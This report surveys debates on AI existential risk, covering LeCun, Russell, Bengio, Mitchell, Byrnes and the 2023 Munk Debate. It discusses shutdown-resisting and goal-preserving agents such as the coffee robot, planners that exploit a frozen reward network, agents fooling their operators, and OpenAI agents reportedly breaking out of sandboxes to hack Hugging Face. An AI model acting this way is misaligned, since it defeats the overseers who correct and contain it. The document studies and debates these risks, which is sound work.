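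"That's what we are doing, all the time," Russell answered. Social media companies had built systems to choose whatever content got the most clicks. He also mentioned photo labelling, where engineers train a system to minimize its total number of errors. If every error counts the same, mistaking one breed of dog for another is as bad as labelling two Black people as gorillas, as Google's photo service did to the programmer Jacky Alciné and a friend.

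LeCun, who was in a position to know, said that Facebook had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier and had stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. He said it had also acted against clickbait and favoured posts shared by friends over posts from publishers. He gave this as an example of the mechanism he recommended, in which people change an objective quickly when problems appear.

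Russell thought the Facebook case proved his own point, because Facebook stopped when the objective turned out to be wrong. The platform was not super-smart, but he called it super-powerful because it reached billions of people for hours every day. Capable engineers had still given it the wrong objective. LeCun found the story unremarkable. He said early jetliners lost wings and early cars had no seat belts, and people corrected those mistakes too.

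LeCun and Russell are each partly right. The Facebook example refutes the builder claim as LeCun first stated it, since nobody at Facebook was unbelievably stupid. It also shows that a company can find a bad objective and replace it. But Facebook found the fault only after the system was running at full scale, so the example doesn't support the testing claim. LeCun was defending the weaker claim that people can repair a system in use, which is reasonable when the damage is limited and the system does nothing to prevent the repair.

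Facebook's ranking system could not prevent people from changing its objective, because it did not represent the possibility that they might. The coffee robot can take that possibility into account. If the 1 percent chance of a shutdown were instead a 1 percent chance that someone would rewrite its objective so that it no longer fetched coffee, the robot would have the same reason to lock the door. Bostrom had listed the preservation of final goals among the instrumental goals that most agents would share. LeCun's plan to amend the objective later therefore needs a machine that will let people do it.

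Russell used the fossil fuel industry as an example of an optimizer that resists correction. LeCun had written that threats to human existence "have to be explicitly designed as such", and Russell asked whether anyone had explicitly designed climate change. He argued that people created corporations to maximize profit, and that the oil companies had anticipated global warming five decades earlier and campaigned successfully against the remedy. LeCun regarded this as a problem of law and economics that has little to do with AI. He said humanity has long used laws to correct corporations and governments, though he admitted this occasionally fails. He expected machines to be much easier to correct than people, because engineers can modify a machine's objective directly.

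### What remained in dispute

Bengio summarized the dispute as a question of whether people could handle the gap between the objective they write down and what they value, which a powerful enough AI might exploit. He thought it wasn't clear that they could, though it was reasonable to hope so. He suggested that perhaps LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9 percent probability of success and Russell was not. If so, they disagreed about how much risk is acceptable and might have agreed about how the AI would behave. If failure would kill all eight billion people, the remaining 0.1 percent is an expected loss of eight million lives. But 99.9 percent was Bengio's figure, and nobody in the thread had a way to measure the probability.

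LeCun described the disagreement differently. He thought everyone could accept that designers can't predict all the consequences of an objective, and that they must therefore be able to update it and must do so when bad effects appear. He doubted the risk of accidentally producing a system that was powerful enough to threaten humanity and had a bad objective no one could modify. Bengio replied in his last comment that as agents become more powerful, they can exploit a faulty objective more easily and each fault does more harm, which leaves little warning or time to react.

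LeCun also proposed that if an AI were clever enough to foil our attempts to set its objective, an equally powerful AI could set the objective for us. He compared this to a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network produces images and a second, the discriminator, judges whether they look real. Bengio replied that such judges tend to be biased. If you freeze the judge and keep training the other network against it, that network ends up producing one kind of output that the judge happens to score highly. The same problem came up four years later in a criticism of the design LeCun developed to make machines safe.

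### Objective-driven AI

LeCun set out that design in a 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. The design depends on a world model, which predicts the state of the world that would follow from the present state and an imagined action. LeCun and Manyika explain in *Learning Abstractions* (2026) that people can give such a system a target state, and it then searches for a series of actions that would lead there. A pure language model produces one word after another without this kind of search.

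LeCun (2023), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a set of slides for a talk at MIT, gives the system two sorts of objective. The task objective measures how far a predicted state is from the goal, and guardrail objectives are fixed terms that keep the system safe. In simplified form, the machine looks for the plan with the lowest value of

cost = distance from the goal + guardrail costs

In his 2024 Harvard lecture *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun described such a system as safe by design rather than by fine-tuning, the extra training that adjusts how a finished model behaves. He drew the same contrast with language models in a February 2025 talk in Paris, which Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* partly transcribes.

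These guardrails work better than a penalty for pressing a button because they apply to the predicted result, whatever action leads to it. If one of them protects the person's ability to reach the off switch, it counts equally against pressing the button, locking the door and lying about the coffee. The engineers don't have to list every bad action, but they do need a guardrail that detects the bad result in every form it might take.

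In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023), Steven Byrnes, a researcher who works full-time on how to give brain-like AI good motives, argues that nobody knows how to do this. He focuses on the part of the 2022 design that LeCun calls the intrinsic cost, a hard-wired module that measures the machine's discomfort. The machine's ultimate goal is to keep that discomfort low over the long run. LeCun suggests that the module might include something like hunger, pain and curiosity, along with pleasure at the joy of nearby humans and displeasure at their pain.

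Byrnes first objects that hunger, pain and curiosity all give the machine reasons to escape human control. If hunger makes it keep its battery charged, and it sees that people might not recharge it, it has a reason to make sure it doesn't need their permission. He thinks removing these drives wouldn't solve the problem, because the machine may need curiosity to learn at all, and useful goals such as designing a better solar cell create the same incentives.

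LeCun's paper describes the kinder drives in only a few phrases, so Byrnes guesses how engineers might build them. They would record video from the robot's cameras and pay people to rate each frame from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether nearby humans are feeling joy, whether anyone is praising the robot and whether anyone is in pain. They would then train a network to reproduce the ratings, freeze it and install it in the machine. Byrnes imagines the machine strapping people into beds and giving them heroin drips that make them so delirious they keep thanking it. This scene might get the top score for joy, praise and company, and the lowest for pain.

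This resembles Loosemore's nanny, but the machine relies on a frozen network, as Yudkowsky's smiley machine did, so people begging for help would affect its choice of plan only if the network lowered the plan's score in response. The danger is greater because the machine searches for plans with good scores. An ordinary error in the network might never matter, but a search through a very wide range of plans will tend to find the bad plans that the network mistakenly scores well. Bengio had made the same point about frozen judges.

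Byrnes sees no strong reason to expect an outcome other than the heroin drips, though he doesn't claim it is certain. He also thinks a solution probably exists, because most humans have kind impulses and something in the brain produces them. Byrnes had to invent the module's details, so LeCun could fairly reply that he would build it differently. But the general problem remains whenever engineers train a guardrail from examples and then let a powerful planner search for plans that satisfy it.

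The 2022 paper is also in some tension with what LeCun said on Facebook in 2019, when his main safeguard was that people could change a machine's objective whenever it went wrong. In the paper, neither learning nor "external modifications" may change the intrinsic cost, because otherwise the machine's behaviour might drift. Both precautions make sense, but engineers who lock the objective to protect it from tampering also lock in any mistake they made, at least until they build the next version.

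LeCun has since granted the central point. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025) records an interview in Geneva in which he said that objectives and guardrails would make AI safe by construction, just as engineers make jetliners safe. He acknowledged that the problem of how to design or train those objectives is unsolved. His interviewer, Nicholas Thompson of *The Atlantic*, pointed out that governments regulate aviation heavily and AI hardly at all.

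### LeCun against Bengio, 2026

By then Bengio was far from the neutral role he had taken in the debate. In 2019 he had written that there were reasons to think such machines were not imminent. In *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he says ChatGPT made him realize that the field was moving much faster than he and his colleagues had anticipated. He now advocates what he calls Scientist AI, a system that helps people understand the world and monitor other AI systems but is not an agent.

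Bengio presented the idea at the AI Impact Summit in Delhi in February 2026, and LeCun attacked it in a social media post, which the blog post *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026) reproduces. By LeCun's account, Bengio wanted AI systems to make predictions without any goal, because goals would give them dangerous drives. LeCun replied that no system can do anything useful without an objective. He agreed with Bengio that language models are intrinsically unsafe, but said this was "precisely because they don't have any objectives" and merely imitate the people who wrote their training text. He wanted AI systems that can only pursue the goals people give them, within guardrails they cannot break.

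Language models do have objectives during training, such as predicting the next word. LeCun's complaint is that, after training, they produce answers without searching for a result that satisfies any goal. In 2019 he had found this reassuring. He told Russell that engineers train AI systems in advance, and that the systems then carry out their tasks with no regard to the objective, "hence with no way to spontaneously deviate" from what they had learned. In 2026 he treated the same feature as the source of the danger.

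LeCun's remedy is also close to what Russell fears. Without its guardrails, a machine that can only pursue the goal it has would be Russell's coffee robot. Russell therefore wants to give up fixed objectives and build machines that are uncertain about what people want, while LeCun would keep the objectives and make the guardrails good enough. LeCun sounded relaxed about the result in Delhi that week. Digital Watch's *Fireside Conversation* (2026) reports him predicting that everyone will manage a staff of intelligent machines, perhaps smarter than their managers, that will "do our bidding".

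### Who has to be clever

LeCun's argument depends on engineers building in safeguards, and in 2026 he criticized engineers who had not. In July, AI agents belonging to OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, on their own initiative. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports that LeCun called such incidents "totally preventable". He said the agents were doing exactly what people had asked, but the sandboxes, the closed environments that should have contained them, were "leaky and horribly designed". He added that many AI labs lack a fundamental understanding of cybersecurity.

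This diagnosis may well be right, and a preventable accident doesn't show that a catastrophe is likely. LeCun can also say that the labs were running language models, not the kind of machine he recommends. But in 2019 he thought that only stupid or incompetent people would build a powerful system without proper safeguards, and by his account of the Hugging Face attack, some of the best-funded engineers in the world did something similar. In October the Korean journalist Park Ji-eun (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"*, reported him saying in Seoul that developing AI is safer than building jets if people set proper safety standards, a claim that depends mostly on that condition.

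LeCun's version of the objection keeps Pinker's claim about the engineers but not his claim that the machine would know better. He told Russell that instrumental convergence would matter only in "a fantasy world" where people were smart enough to design superintelligent machines yet gave them moronic objectives with no safeguards. His coffee robot spares the person because its objective heavily penalizes pressing the button, and it would do so even if it didn't understand the reason for the penalty. Even Rossi, who spoke of a robot understanding that coffee isn't worth a life, expected its designers to supply that understanding. The objection here therefore rests almost entirely on what the builders would do. A language model that perfectly grasps a vague request is good evidence for Pinker's claim about the machine, but weak evidence about whether LeCun's engineers would include the right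 safeguards.

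## Mitchell's argument that common sense and values come with general intelligence

LeCun expected engineers to keep a superintelligent machine from doing harm, and he said little about whether the machine itself would know better. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, makes an argument about the machine. Her *New York Times* essay from the autumn of 2019, *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'*, responds to a question Stuart Russell had asked in the same newspaper. Russell imagined a superintelligent climate control system with the job of restoring carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels, and asked what would happen if it decided that the solution was to reduce the human population to zero.

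Mitchell replies that this machine, which she calls "strangely mechanical", combines qualities that do not go together. It has the general wisdom and social skills in Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, and it keeps the speed, precision and programmability of a computer, but it lacks an ordinary person's common sense.

Mitchell argues that human intelligence is a strongly integrated system, whose emotions, desires and sense of self can't easily be separated from the rest. If a generally intelligent machine ever exists, she expects its objectives to develop in the same way, along with its other qualities, through its life in human society and culture. Common sense, values and social judgement would then temper its pursuit of any objective, because general intelligence cannot exist without them. On this view, the climate machine would not wipe out humanity to achieve its goal.

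Mitchell argues for the compliance claim (that an AI which knows what people meant would act on it) by explaining how a machine might come to behave well. Pinker offered no such argument and simply counted good behaviour as part of intelligence.

Mitchell also doubts that a thinking machine would keep a computer's mechanical powers. She borrows a question from Douglas Hofstadter's book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, which asks whether a thinking computer would be able to add fast. Hofstadter answered "perhaps not". Our neurons constantly perform elaborate calculations, but we can't use them directly to add up a grocery bill. A thinking program might likewise be unable to use its own hardware's arithmetic. This is a good point about minds, but it limits machines rather little, because a program that can write and run other programs can get round the barrier as a person does with a calculator, only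 much faster.

### Human minds and other minds

Mitchell gives her evidence for the integrated mind in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), a paper on four fallacies that lead to overconfident predictions about AI. One of them is the belief that intelligence is all in the brain. Mitchell cites neuroscientists who find that the brain structures behind thought are richly linked to those that control sensing and movement, and linguists who trace abstract concepts to bodily metaphors. She also suggests that the emotions and "irrational" biases of social life may make intelligence possible, and writes that nothing in psychology or neuroscience supports the idea of a pure rationality separable from them.

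All of this is evidence about humans. *Review of “Why AI is Harder Than We Think”*, a forum post from 2021, objects that human reasoning may be bound up with our biases, but an artificial general intelligence need not work the same way. Similarly, aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings, although every animal that flies under its own power flaps. The discussion below the post gives the example of a chess program with plenty of computing power that would very cleverly pursue the silly goal of protecting its pawns at all costs instead of its king. The example doesn't quite answer Mitchell, because her argument is about general intelligence, which a chess program lacks.

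In 2019 Mitchell wrote "I can't prove it, but I believe" that general intelligence cannot be isolated from our apparent shortcomings. The 2021 paper ends by listing, among its open questions, how far anyone can disentangle the dimensions of human cognition. She gave a talk on the same theme at a workshop that March. According to the summary in *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell, 2021), human learning depends on motives such as curiosity and objectives such as cooperation, and it would be too hasty to dismiss these as mere quirks of human design, since any generally intelligent system might need them to some degree.

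Common sense and values might be inseparable from general intelligence, but Mitchell's warning against assuming too quickly that they can be separated doesn't show that they are inseparable. Nobody has seen a nonhuman general intelligence, so Bostrom's side has no example either. Mitchell's claim works better as a forecast than as a refutation of Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which is only about what is possible. A highly intelligent machine devoted to making paperclips could be possible even if people never build anything like it.

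Even if she is right about machines, they would not necessarily be safe. Her list of inseparable attributes includes "a strong sense of selfhood and autonomy". Russell's coffee robot resists being switched off only because that would stop it from fetching coffee, but a machine with a strong sense of self might resist for its own sake. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, who commented on a draft of her paper and spoke after her at the workshop, argued that agents have instrumental reasons to deceive people and to secure their own autonomy. He advised against building them and proposed that AI systems should only suggest solutions for humans to judge.

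### The podcast debate with Russell

Russell and Mitchell debated in February 2021 on *The quest for true AI is one of the great existential risks*, a podcast from the Canadian charity Munk Debates. Russell argued for the motion in the title and Mitchell argued against it.

According to *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*, a forum post by a listener, much of the debate was about the word "intelligence". Mitchell said that a truly intelligent machine would understand what we mean when our instructions are incomplete. A general-purpose AI that burned up all the energy in the universe to do a simple task we gave it would lack common sense that even humans have, she said, and we would be wrong to call its intelligence superhuman.

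Russell answered that powerful AI systems could plausibly pursue either beneficial or harmful goals, and that it seems very difficult to capture what we mean by "good" in one objective fixed in advance. According to a summary of the episode by the Computing Community Consortium, an American computing-research body on whose council Mitchell sat, he also compared our position to that of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and so lost his food and his family. An AI with a fixed objective, such as maximizing clicks, works as though the rest of the world didn't matter.

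Midas is a better example than the climate machine because his story involves no misunderstanding: he gets exactly what he asked for. But Russell's answer assumes that people will give the machine a fixed objective, and Mitchell denies that a general intelligence could take one. So far as these accounts show, Russell answered her claim about understanding but not her claim about where a machine's goals would come from.

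The listener thought Russell and Mitchell were using the word "intelligent" differently rather than disagreeing about machines. Russell used it for systems that can flexibly steer the future towards many different goals, and Mitchell used it for something closer to being friendly and helpful. The listener wished they had discussed whether a system with the first quality but not the second would be dangerous. That question would have been awkward for Mitchell, because if a machine needs values to count as generally intelligent, her argument gives no reassurance about a machine that has no values but is very good at getting results. Her other answer was that superintelligence is a long way off and that AI used for surveillance, or with racial and gender bias built into it, deserves the attention now.

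### Two senses of common sense

In 2023, after Mitchell had taken part in a public debate on AI risk, Steven Byrnes, the critic of LeCun's design, wrote out what he would say to change her mind. One of his points, which addresses the centre of her argument, was that "common sense" covers two different things: how the world is, such as mice being smaller than elephants, and how people ought to behave, such as not murdering your friend and taking his stuff. High-functioning sociopaths are good at the first kind and aware of the second, but the second does not motivate them. Byrnes expects AI to turn out the same way unless people make a specific effort, with new technical ideas, to prevent it.

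Russell's climate machine could kill everyone without making a factual mistake. Doing so would cut emissions, and the machine may know that people do not want to die and that its operators would be horrified. Mitchell is convincing when she says that general intelligence requires common sense, if this means a wide knowledge of the world, including what people want. But that knowledge would temper the machine's pursuit of its goal only if the machine also cared about what people want.

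Mitchell could answer that the two kinds of common sense are inseparable because they develop together, as they do in most people. Sociopaths are a difficult case for this answer because they have human bodies, a culture and usually an ordinary upbringing, yet they end up with only one of the two kinds. One critic of the 2021 paper granted that future AI would probably have emotions, cultural biases and a strong sense of self, but pointed out that sociopaths have all of these too.

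Such people are rare, which helps Mitchell's argument somewhat if the question is what usually happens rather than what could happen. But people are born with social instincts that evolution supplied, and a machine would have only what its makers and its training gave it. Growing up in a loving family would not give a crocodile those instincts. Mitchell's argument requires upbringing to be the main source of common sense and values, and the human evidence can't show that it would be, because no human child has ever been raised without the instincts.

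### Inserted goals

Mitchell returned to the subject in December 2022 with an essay for Quanta Magazine, *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* She recalls an old computer with a command called DWIM, short for "Do What I Mean". If she made an error, she could type DWIM and the machine would guess what she had intended, surprisingly often correctly. She presents alignment as a larger version of this problem, and says alignment researchers see machines' inability to discern what we really want as a threat to human existence.

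That describes only part of their worry. A superintelligent "Do What I Mean" (DWIM) program would presumably always guess correctly what its users meant, but the standard reply is that it might still have no reason to act on the guess.

Mitchell's critics have complained more often about another part of the essay. She writes that the argument for catastrophe assumes that humans could "insert" any goal into a superintelligent agent. She thinks a machine's goals would have to develop, as ours do, through its "social and cultural upbringing". Readers on AI risk forums replied that the argument assumes no such thing, and that much of the danger comes from nobody knowing how to insert a goal. Nate Soares of MIRI has taken a similar position. He agreed with the writer Yascha Mounk that ordinary software follows its instructions too literally but can be fixed, whereas the way developers build AI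 makes it much harder to understand or control.

The correction fairly describes what they now believe, but Mitchell did not invent the word "insert". Russell had written "if we insert the wrong objective into the machine", and the programmers in Bostrom's best-known stories write the goal themselves. Mitchell also knew that alignment researchers wanted to get away from inserted goals, because the same essay describes inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers people's preferences by watching them instead of receiving an objective to maximize. She doubts that this method can teach a value such as truthfulness, which we sometimes want an assistant to temper to protect someone's privacy or safety.

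The two sides agree on more than either seems to have noticed. Both think that a general AI's goals would emerge from a process its makers do not fully control. Mitchell wrote in 2019 that its objectives would not be easily "inserted" or "aligned", and Soares could make the same point as a warning. She is less worried than Soares because she expects human society to give the AI decent goals, as it does for most children.

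### What language models changed

Mitchell's essay for Quanta came out within weeks of ChatGPT's release. In a July 2026 interview for Quanta, *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?*, the mathematician Steven Strogatz asked what had surprised her most. She said she "never would've dreamed" that training on huge amounts of human language and images could take AI so far. Strogatz also raised the unit distance problem, a question from the mathematician Paul Erdős that an AI had recently solved by joining two parts of mathematics in a new way, and Mitchell called the solution creative.

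Mitchell has not changed her theory of intelligence in response to the evidence. In 2025 she recommended an interview she had given to the writer Jessica Nordell, *How Your Cheese-Powered Baby Trounces AI*, and mentioned the "dualistic assumptions" behind AI's idea of intelligence. In *Jagged Intelligence*, a June 2026 essay for The Yale Review, she again rejects the belief that people can separate a "pristine and rational" intelligence from bodies, emotions and caring. She says language models have no self-generated desires or motivations. The Decoder reported that when a *New York Times* columnist wrote in 2025 about chatbots with hidden agendas of their own, Mitchell answered that their training data explained the behaviour.

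Some of the evidence since then weakens Mitchell's argument. In 2021 she listed carrying on a conversation among the hardest challenges for machines, but in 2026 she wrote that AI can converse on seemingly any topic. Language models learned to do this without a body, a childhood or, in her view, any feelings. If so much general ability is possible without these, it is harder to argue that the rest of general intelligence requires them.

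She replies that this ability is "jagged", excellent on some problems and surprisingly poor on similar ones. One of her examples is an arithmetic problem in which a boy picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, with five of Sunday's kiwis a bit smaller than average. The small ones still count, so the answer is 190, but irrelevant remarks like this made several models do much worse. Particular failures like this one tend to disappear as models improve, though Mitchell says puzzling failures in general have not.

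Jaggedness fits Mitchell's view that these systems don't think as we do, but it weakens her 2019 argument. She observes that in humans one skill often predicts similar skills, and that in AI it does not. A machine can therefore have one ability without another that usually accompanies it in people, which she thought unlikely for intelligence and values. A jagged machine could be brilliant at planning and unreliable about what matters to people, which is close to the machine Russell fears. LeCun's account of the Hugging Face break-in suggests that such a machine could do damage without desires of its own.

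Mitchell can reply that such systems aren't generally intelligent, and that a generally intelligent machine would have common sense and values integrated with its intelligence, as humans do. This reply preserves the theory, but the theory then doesn't apply to the systems people are building now.

A version of her argument that suits language models better appeared in the discussion below the 2021 review. On this version, it may be exceedingly difficult to make an AI that maximizes paperclips and has no other human values, because people produced the data it learns from. The machine would learn values from human writing, and would need no body or childhood. Researchers can test this version, unlike the claim about all possible minds, by checking whether models act on the values they have read about.

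### Mitchell and Loosemore

Of the restatements, Mitchell's is the closest to Loosemore's 2014 argument. Both hold that people who tell disaster stories about AI have imagined a peculiar mechanical mind and called it superintelligent. Both take humans as the model for the alternative, a mind in which a great many influences jointly determine behavior and no single goal can take over. They also try to show that a truly intelligent machine would behave sensibly, which Pinker mostly assumes.

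Loosemore argued from logic that a machine cannot know it makes mistakes and still act as though it never does. Mitchell argues from what scientists have learned about people, so her case is open to evidence in a way that his was not, and she claims less certainty for it. Loosemore's badly designed machine discovers its fault and rebuilds itself, whereas Mitchell's has no such fault because its goals and its good sense were never separate. A listener commenting on the podcast debate suspected that she was tacitly relying on something like Loosemore's repair, with the machine checking its core programming for gaps between what its makers said and what they meant. The commenter thought an AI could work that way but that nothing guarantees it, since a person can learn that their parents wanted them to want something else and still keep their own desires. Mitchell's written argument doesn't need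 the repair, but it does depend on the machine's upbringing having succeeded.

The larger difference is that Loosemore argued about how a superintelligence would behave, while Mitchell doubts that one is coming. In 2019 she put general AI "many decades, if not centuries" away and suggested that superintelligence without human limitations may be a myth. That doubt would be reassuring even if she were wrong that values come with general intelligence, but it has held up less well than her claim about values. By 2026 she was telling Strogatz that her son, a doctoral student in machine learning, worried that AI would soon be doing all the research in his field. She said she didn't know whether she would think the same at his age.

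## The 2023 Munk Debate

LeCun trusted engineers, while Mitchell expected good sense to come with general intelligence, but they argued on the same side on 22 June 2023, before a sold-out audience at Roy Thomson Hall in Toronto. They opposed the resolution that "AI research and development poses an existential threat" (Munk Debates, *Munk Dialogue on AI*, 2023). Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark argued for it. Tegmark is a physicist and machine-learning researcher at MIT and president of the Future of Life Institute, which had published an open letter that spring calling for a pause on giant AI experiments.

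Each speaker gave a six-minute opening statement and a short rebuttal. About forty minutes of open discussion followed, then closing statements. The moderator, Rudyard Griffiths, used Bostrom's definition of an existential risk, which covers the early extinction of Earth's intelligent life and any permanent destruction of its potential. A disaster that killed 1% of people might not qualify.

### LeCun's turbojets

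Griffiths interviewed all four speakers shortly beforehand for The Hub, a Canadian news site. LeCun told him that making AI safe is "just another engineering problem", like making turbojets safe. He said nobody can yet explain how to make human-level AI safe because nobody has invented it, and he compared the demand to asking for safe turbojets in 1930. He also said that such a machine would not simply emerge. People would have to build it on purpose, starting with systems far less intelligent than humans and running them in a sandbox where they could be switched off. On stage, according to Video Highlight's *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, a machine-made summary of the recording, he suggested starting at about the level of a mouse and checking the system's behaviour at each stage before going further.

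He also argued that nobody has an incentive to build dangerous machines, since people will not want them. If engineers found that they couldn't make the technology safe, he said, "we're just not going to build it". As precedents, he cited two ideas from the 1950s that were abandoned as too dangerous: nuclear-powered cars, which people seriously considered, and a nuclear-powered rocket, which the US government paid for work on.

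LeCun was making both the builder claim and the testing claim here, more fully than he had on Facebook in 2019. The nuclear car is a weaker precedent than it looks, because anyone could see the danger in advance and a carmaker that left the idea alone lost nothing to its rivals. Tegmark replied to the turbojet example that step-by-step improvement works for technologies of limited power, because people survive the failures and learn from them. He thought superhuman AI would be too powerful for that.

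LeCun called existing language models of the ChatGPT type "intrinsically unsafe" and bet that within five years they would be replaced by systems that people could steer. He had a possible design for such a system but had not built it. "So we don't know if it works," he told Griffiths, and a moment later he added, "I have a solution. So I'm not worried."

The bet runs until mid-2028, and so far the leading companies still build their strongest systems on language models. If he is right about how unsafe these models are, market pressure has not led engineers to abandon them. He could reply that the incentive will take effect once the systems are capable enough to do serious harm.

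### Bengio's mismatch and Tegmark's three routes

Griffiths asked Bengio why an AI would want to harm anyone. Bengio began with instrumental convergence, the idea that a machine with almost any goal has a reason to keep itself running. To do that, he said, it may need to control its surroundings, including us, and to please or fool us. He added that research in economics and reinforcement learning, which trains systems by reward, shows how hard it is to ask a machine for what we intend. "We can write something, but there's going to be a mismatch," he said, and he thought a powerful machine could amplify that mismatch.

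He went on to say that the mismatch could lead to "actions that maybe the AI doesn't realize is really bad for us". That phrase describes a machine that doesn't know it is causing harm, which is the kind of machine the misunderstanding objection is about. His argument doesn't depend on this ignorance. A machine that has to stay switched on to finish its job has the same reason to fool its operators whether or not it knows they would object, and knowing makes it easier to fool them.

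Tegmark described three ways AI could wipe us out. In one, an AI relentlessly pursues a goal that turns out not to match ours. He compared this to people driving species extinct as a by-product of cutting down a rainforest for money. In another, the AI completely obeys an owner who wants to kill as many people as possible. In the last, nobody intends any harm. Companies that replace their workers and then their chief executives with AI beat those that don't, armies and governments follow, and people end up with no control and no economic use.

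The misunderstanding objection applies only to the case of the mismatched goal. In the murderous owner case, the machine understands its instructions and carries them out, as expected under the compliance claim. In the competition case, each company gets what it requested.

On malicious owners, LeCun argued that good people are more numerous and better funded, so they will have more powerful AI. Steven Byrnes, who has criticized LeCun's design for safe machines, later objected that this argument fails if nobody has worked out how to make a powerful AI reliably good. On competition, the side against the resolution said that people had adapted to writing and calculators without losing their agency. The other side replied that people could turn to mental work when machines outdid their muscles, but superhuman AI would leave them nothing to turn to.

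In *Munk Debate on AI Commentary*, an episode of the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk, Tim Scarfe and David Foster complained that Tegmark claimed an unparalleled "blast radius" for AI without giving a credible mechanism by which it would lead to extinction. This is a fair criticism of the three routes, which give reasons why things might go badly but little detail about how everyone would die.

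### Would it know what we meant?

Before the debate, Mitchell gave Griffiths three main reasons for rejecting the resolution. First, current AI systems have "no agency of their own" and want nothing, so the discussion should be about the harm people do with them. Second, society's institutions and technologies form layers that protect it against sudden shocks. Third, talk of extinction is harmful because it misleads people about AI and could deprive humanity of some of AI's benefits.

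Mitchell supported the point about agency by correcting a *New York Times* report that GPT-4 had hired a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots, and had lied to the worker. She looked into it and found that a person had been prompting the model, had suggested the hiring site and had typed everything in. The correction was useful in 2023, but it applies less to today's agents, such as the OpenAI ones that broke into Hugging Face on their own initiative.

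On stage, Mitchell said that a superintelligent machine would know what we meant, a point neither she nor LeCun made to Griffiths. In her opening statement, she considered three scenarios: a malevolent superintelligence, a well-meaning AI that misinterprets us, and a genocidal group that uses AI as a weapon. Video Highlight reports that she rejected the second scenario, calling it a fallacy to imagine a machine smarter than humans in every respect that lacks a common-sense understanding of them. Such a machine, she argued, would understand why we had asked it to fix climate change and that we didn't want to go extinct in the process. She had said much the same to Stuart Russell in 2021.

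The economist Joshua Gans attended the debate and wrote *Why I am not worried about Superintelligent machines killing us all* (2023) the next day. He summarized Melanie Mitchell as saying that superintelligent machines are not coming soon and that, if they did come, their own intelligence would stop them from destroying the planet. Karl von Wendt, who does public outreach on AI risk and also watched the debate, recalled her words as "It would know what we want".

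Gans's version goes further than von Wendt's. It claims both that the AI would know what we want (the understanding claim) and that this knowledge would stop it (the compliance claim). The summary of her speech links these claims through the idea that intelligence involves insight into one's own goals and the likely effects of one's actions. But the sociopaths in Byrnes's reply to her can have that insight and still not care.

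Mitchell added that it would make no sense to give unchecked autonomy and resources to an AI without these basic parts of intelligence. Her argument is then that a machine with common sense will understand the request, and that people won't hand power to a machine without it. The second part is the builder claim, which makes her opening statement closer to Pinker's argument than to her own 2019 essay. Neither part addresses a machine that has common sense but a different goal, which she had tried to rule out in writing by arguing that values develop along with general intelligence. Bengio had touched on this possibility in his interview, when he said that people might make progress on the intellectual abilities without also reproducing the guardrails that evolution gave us.

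The speakers for the resolution answered her only in general terms. According to Video Highlight, their side said that intelligence is a tool, that a more intelligent Hitler would have been worse, and that it is naive to expect an AI to care about humans because it is smart. A reader of von Wendt's post thought they had missed an obvious reply, which was to grant that the machine would understand our goals but say that it might not care about them.

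Readers argued the point in the discussion below von Wendt's post instead. One noted that "it would know what we want" has two meanings. An AI might be able to work out our wishes from scratch, or it might only avoid misreading an instruction the way a genie does. Von Wendt answered that neither ability determines the AI's goal. The reader agreed that an AI might understand a goal without following it, but said that it might also follow it, and that nobody had proved that the genie will not care. Both are right, so the question needs evidence about actual systems.

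The misunderstanding objection took up part of one six-minute speech by Mitchell. The rest of her case, and all of LeCun's, did not depend on whether machines can learn to understand requests.

### The vote

At the start, 67 percent of the audience agreed with the resolution and 33 percent did not, and 92 percent said they might change their minds. The voting application failed at the end, so Griffiths asked for a show of hands, declared a draw for the time being and promised to email everyone a ballot.

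Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) lists the official result as "Swing: -3% (Con team win)". A reader of von Wendt's post copied the organisers' full tally as 64 percent for and 36 percent against. Global Nerdy's *The Munk Debate on AI R&D*, a blog post from the following week, gives the Con team's gain as 4 percent. The reader suspected that rounding explains the difference, which is possible. If support fell from 67.4 to 63.6 percent, the published figures would be 67 and 64, a difference of 3 points, although the actual drop of 3.8 points rounds to 4.

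Munk Debates also announced that only 3 percent of the audience had changed their opinions. But three points is the net change, in which people who switched in opposite directions cancel out. Nobody has said how many ticket holders returned the emailed ballot, so the whole swing could come from differences in who replied. Von Wendt tried counting the raised hands of the people seated behind the stage and got almost a tie. By the official figures, nearly two-thirds still agreed with the resolution.

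### Four positions

In *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk against LeCun and Mitchell?* (2023), von Wendt admits to being heavily biased towards the losing side, Bengio and Tegmark. He lists each speaker's position on about ten questions. The four most relevant to this report are reworded below.

| | Tegmark | Bengio | LeCun | Mitchell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is superintelligence possible in the foreseeable future? | Yes | Yes, in 5 to 20 years | Yes, though important parts are missing | No |
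| Could a rogue AI destroy us? | Yes | Yes | No, people won't build AI that isn't safe | No, AI will stay below human level for a long time |
| Would a superintelligence seek power? | Yes | Yes | No, people will make it docile | No, AI has no will of its own |
| Can high intelligence go with any goal? | Yes | Yes | No, intelligence is generally a good thing | No, it would understand what we really want |

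Tegmark and Bengio gave the same answers for much the same reasons, but LeCun and Mitchell agreed on little except that there was no threat. If superintelligence does arrive soon, Mitchell's main reason fails, and she has to rely on the machine understanding what people want or on LeCun's argument that engineers will make it safe. Von Wendt speculated that the difference between LeCun and Mitchell helped their side, because LeCun sounded moderate next to her.

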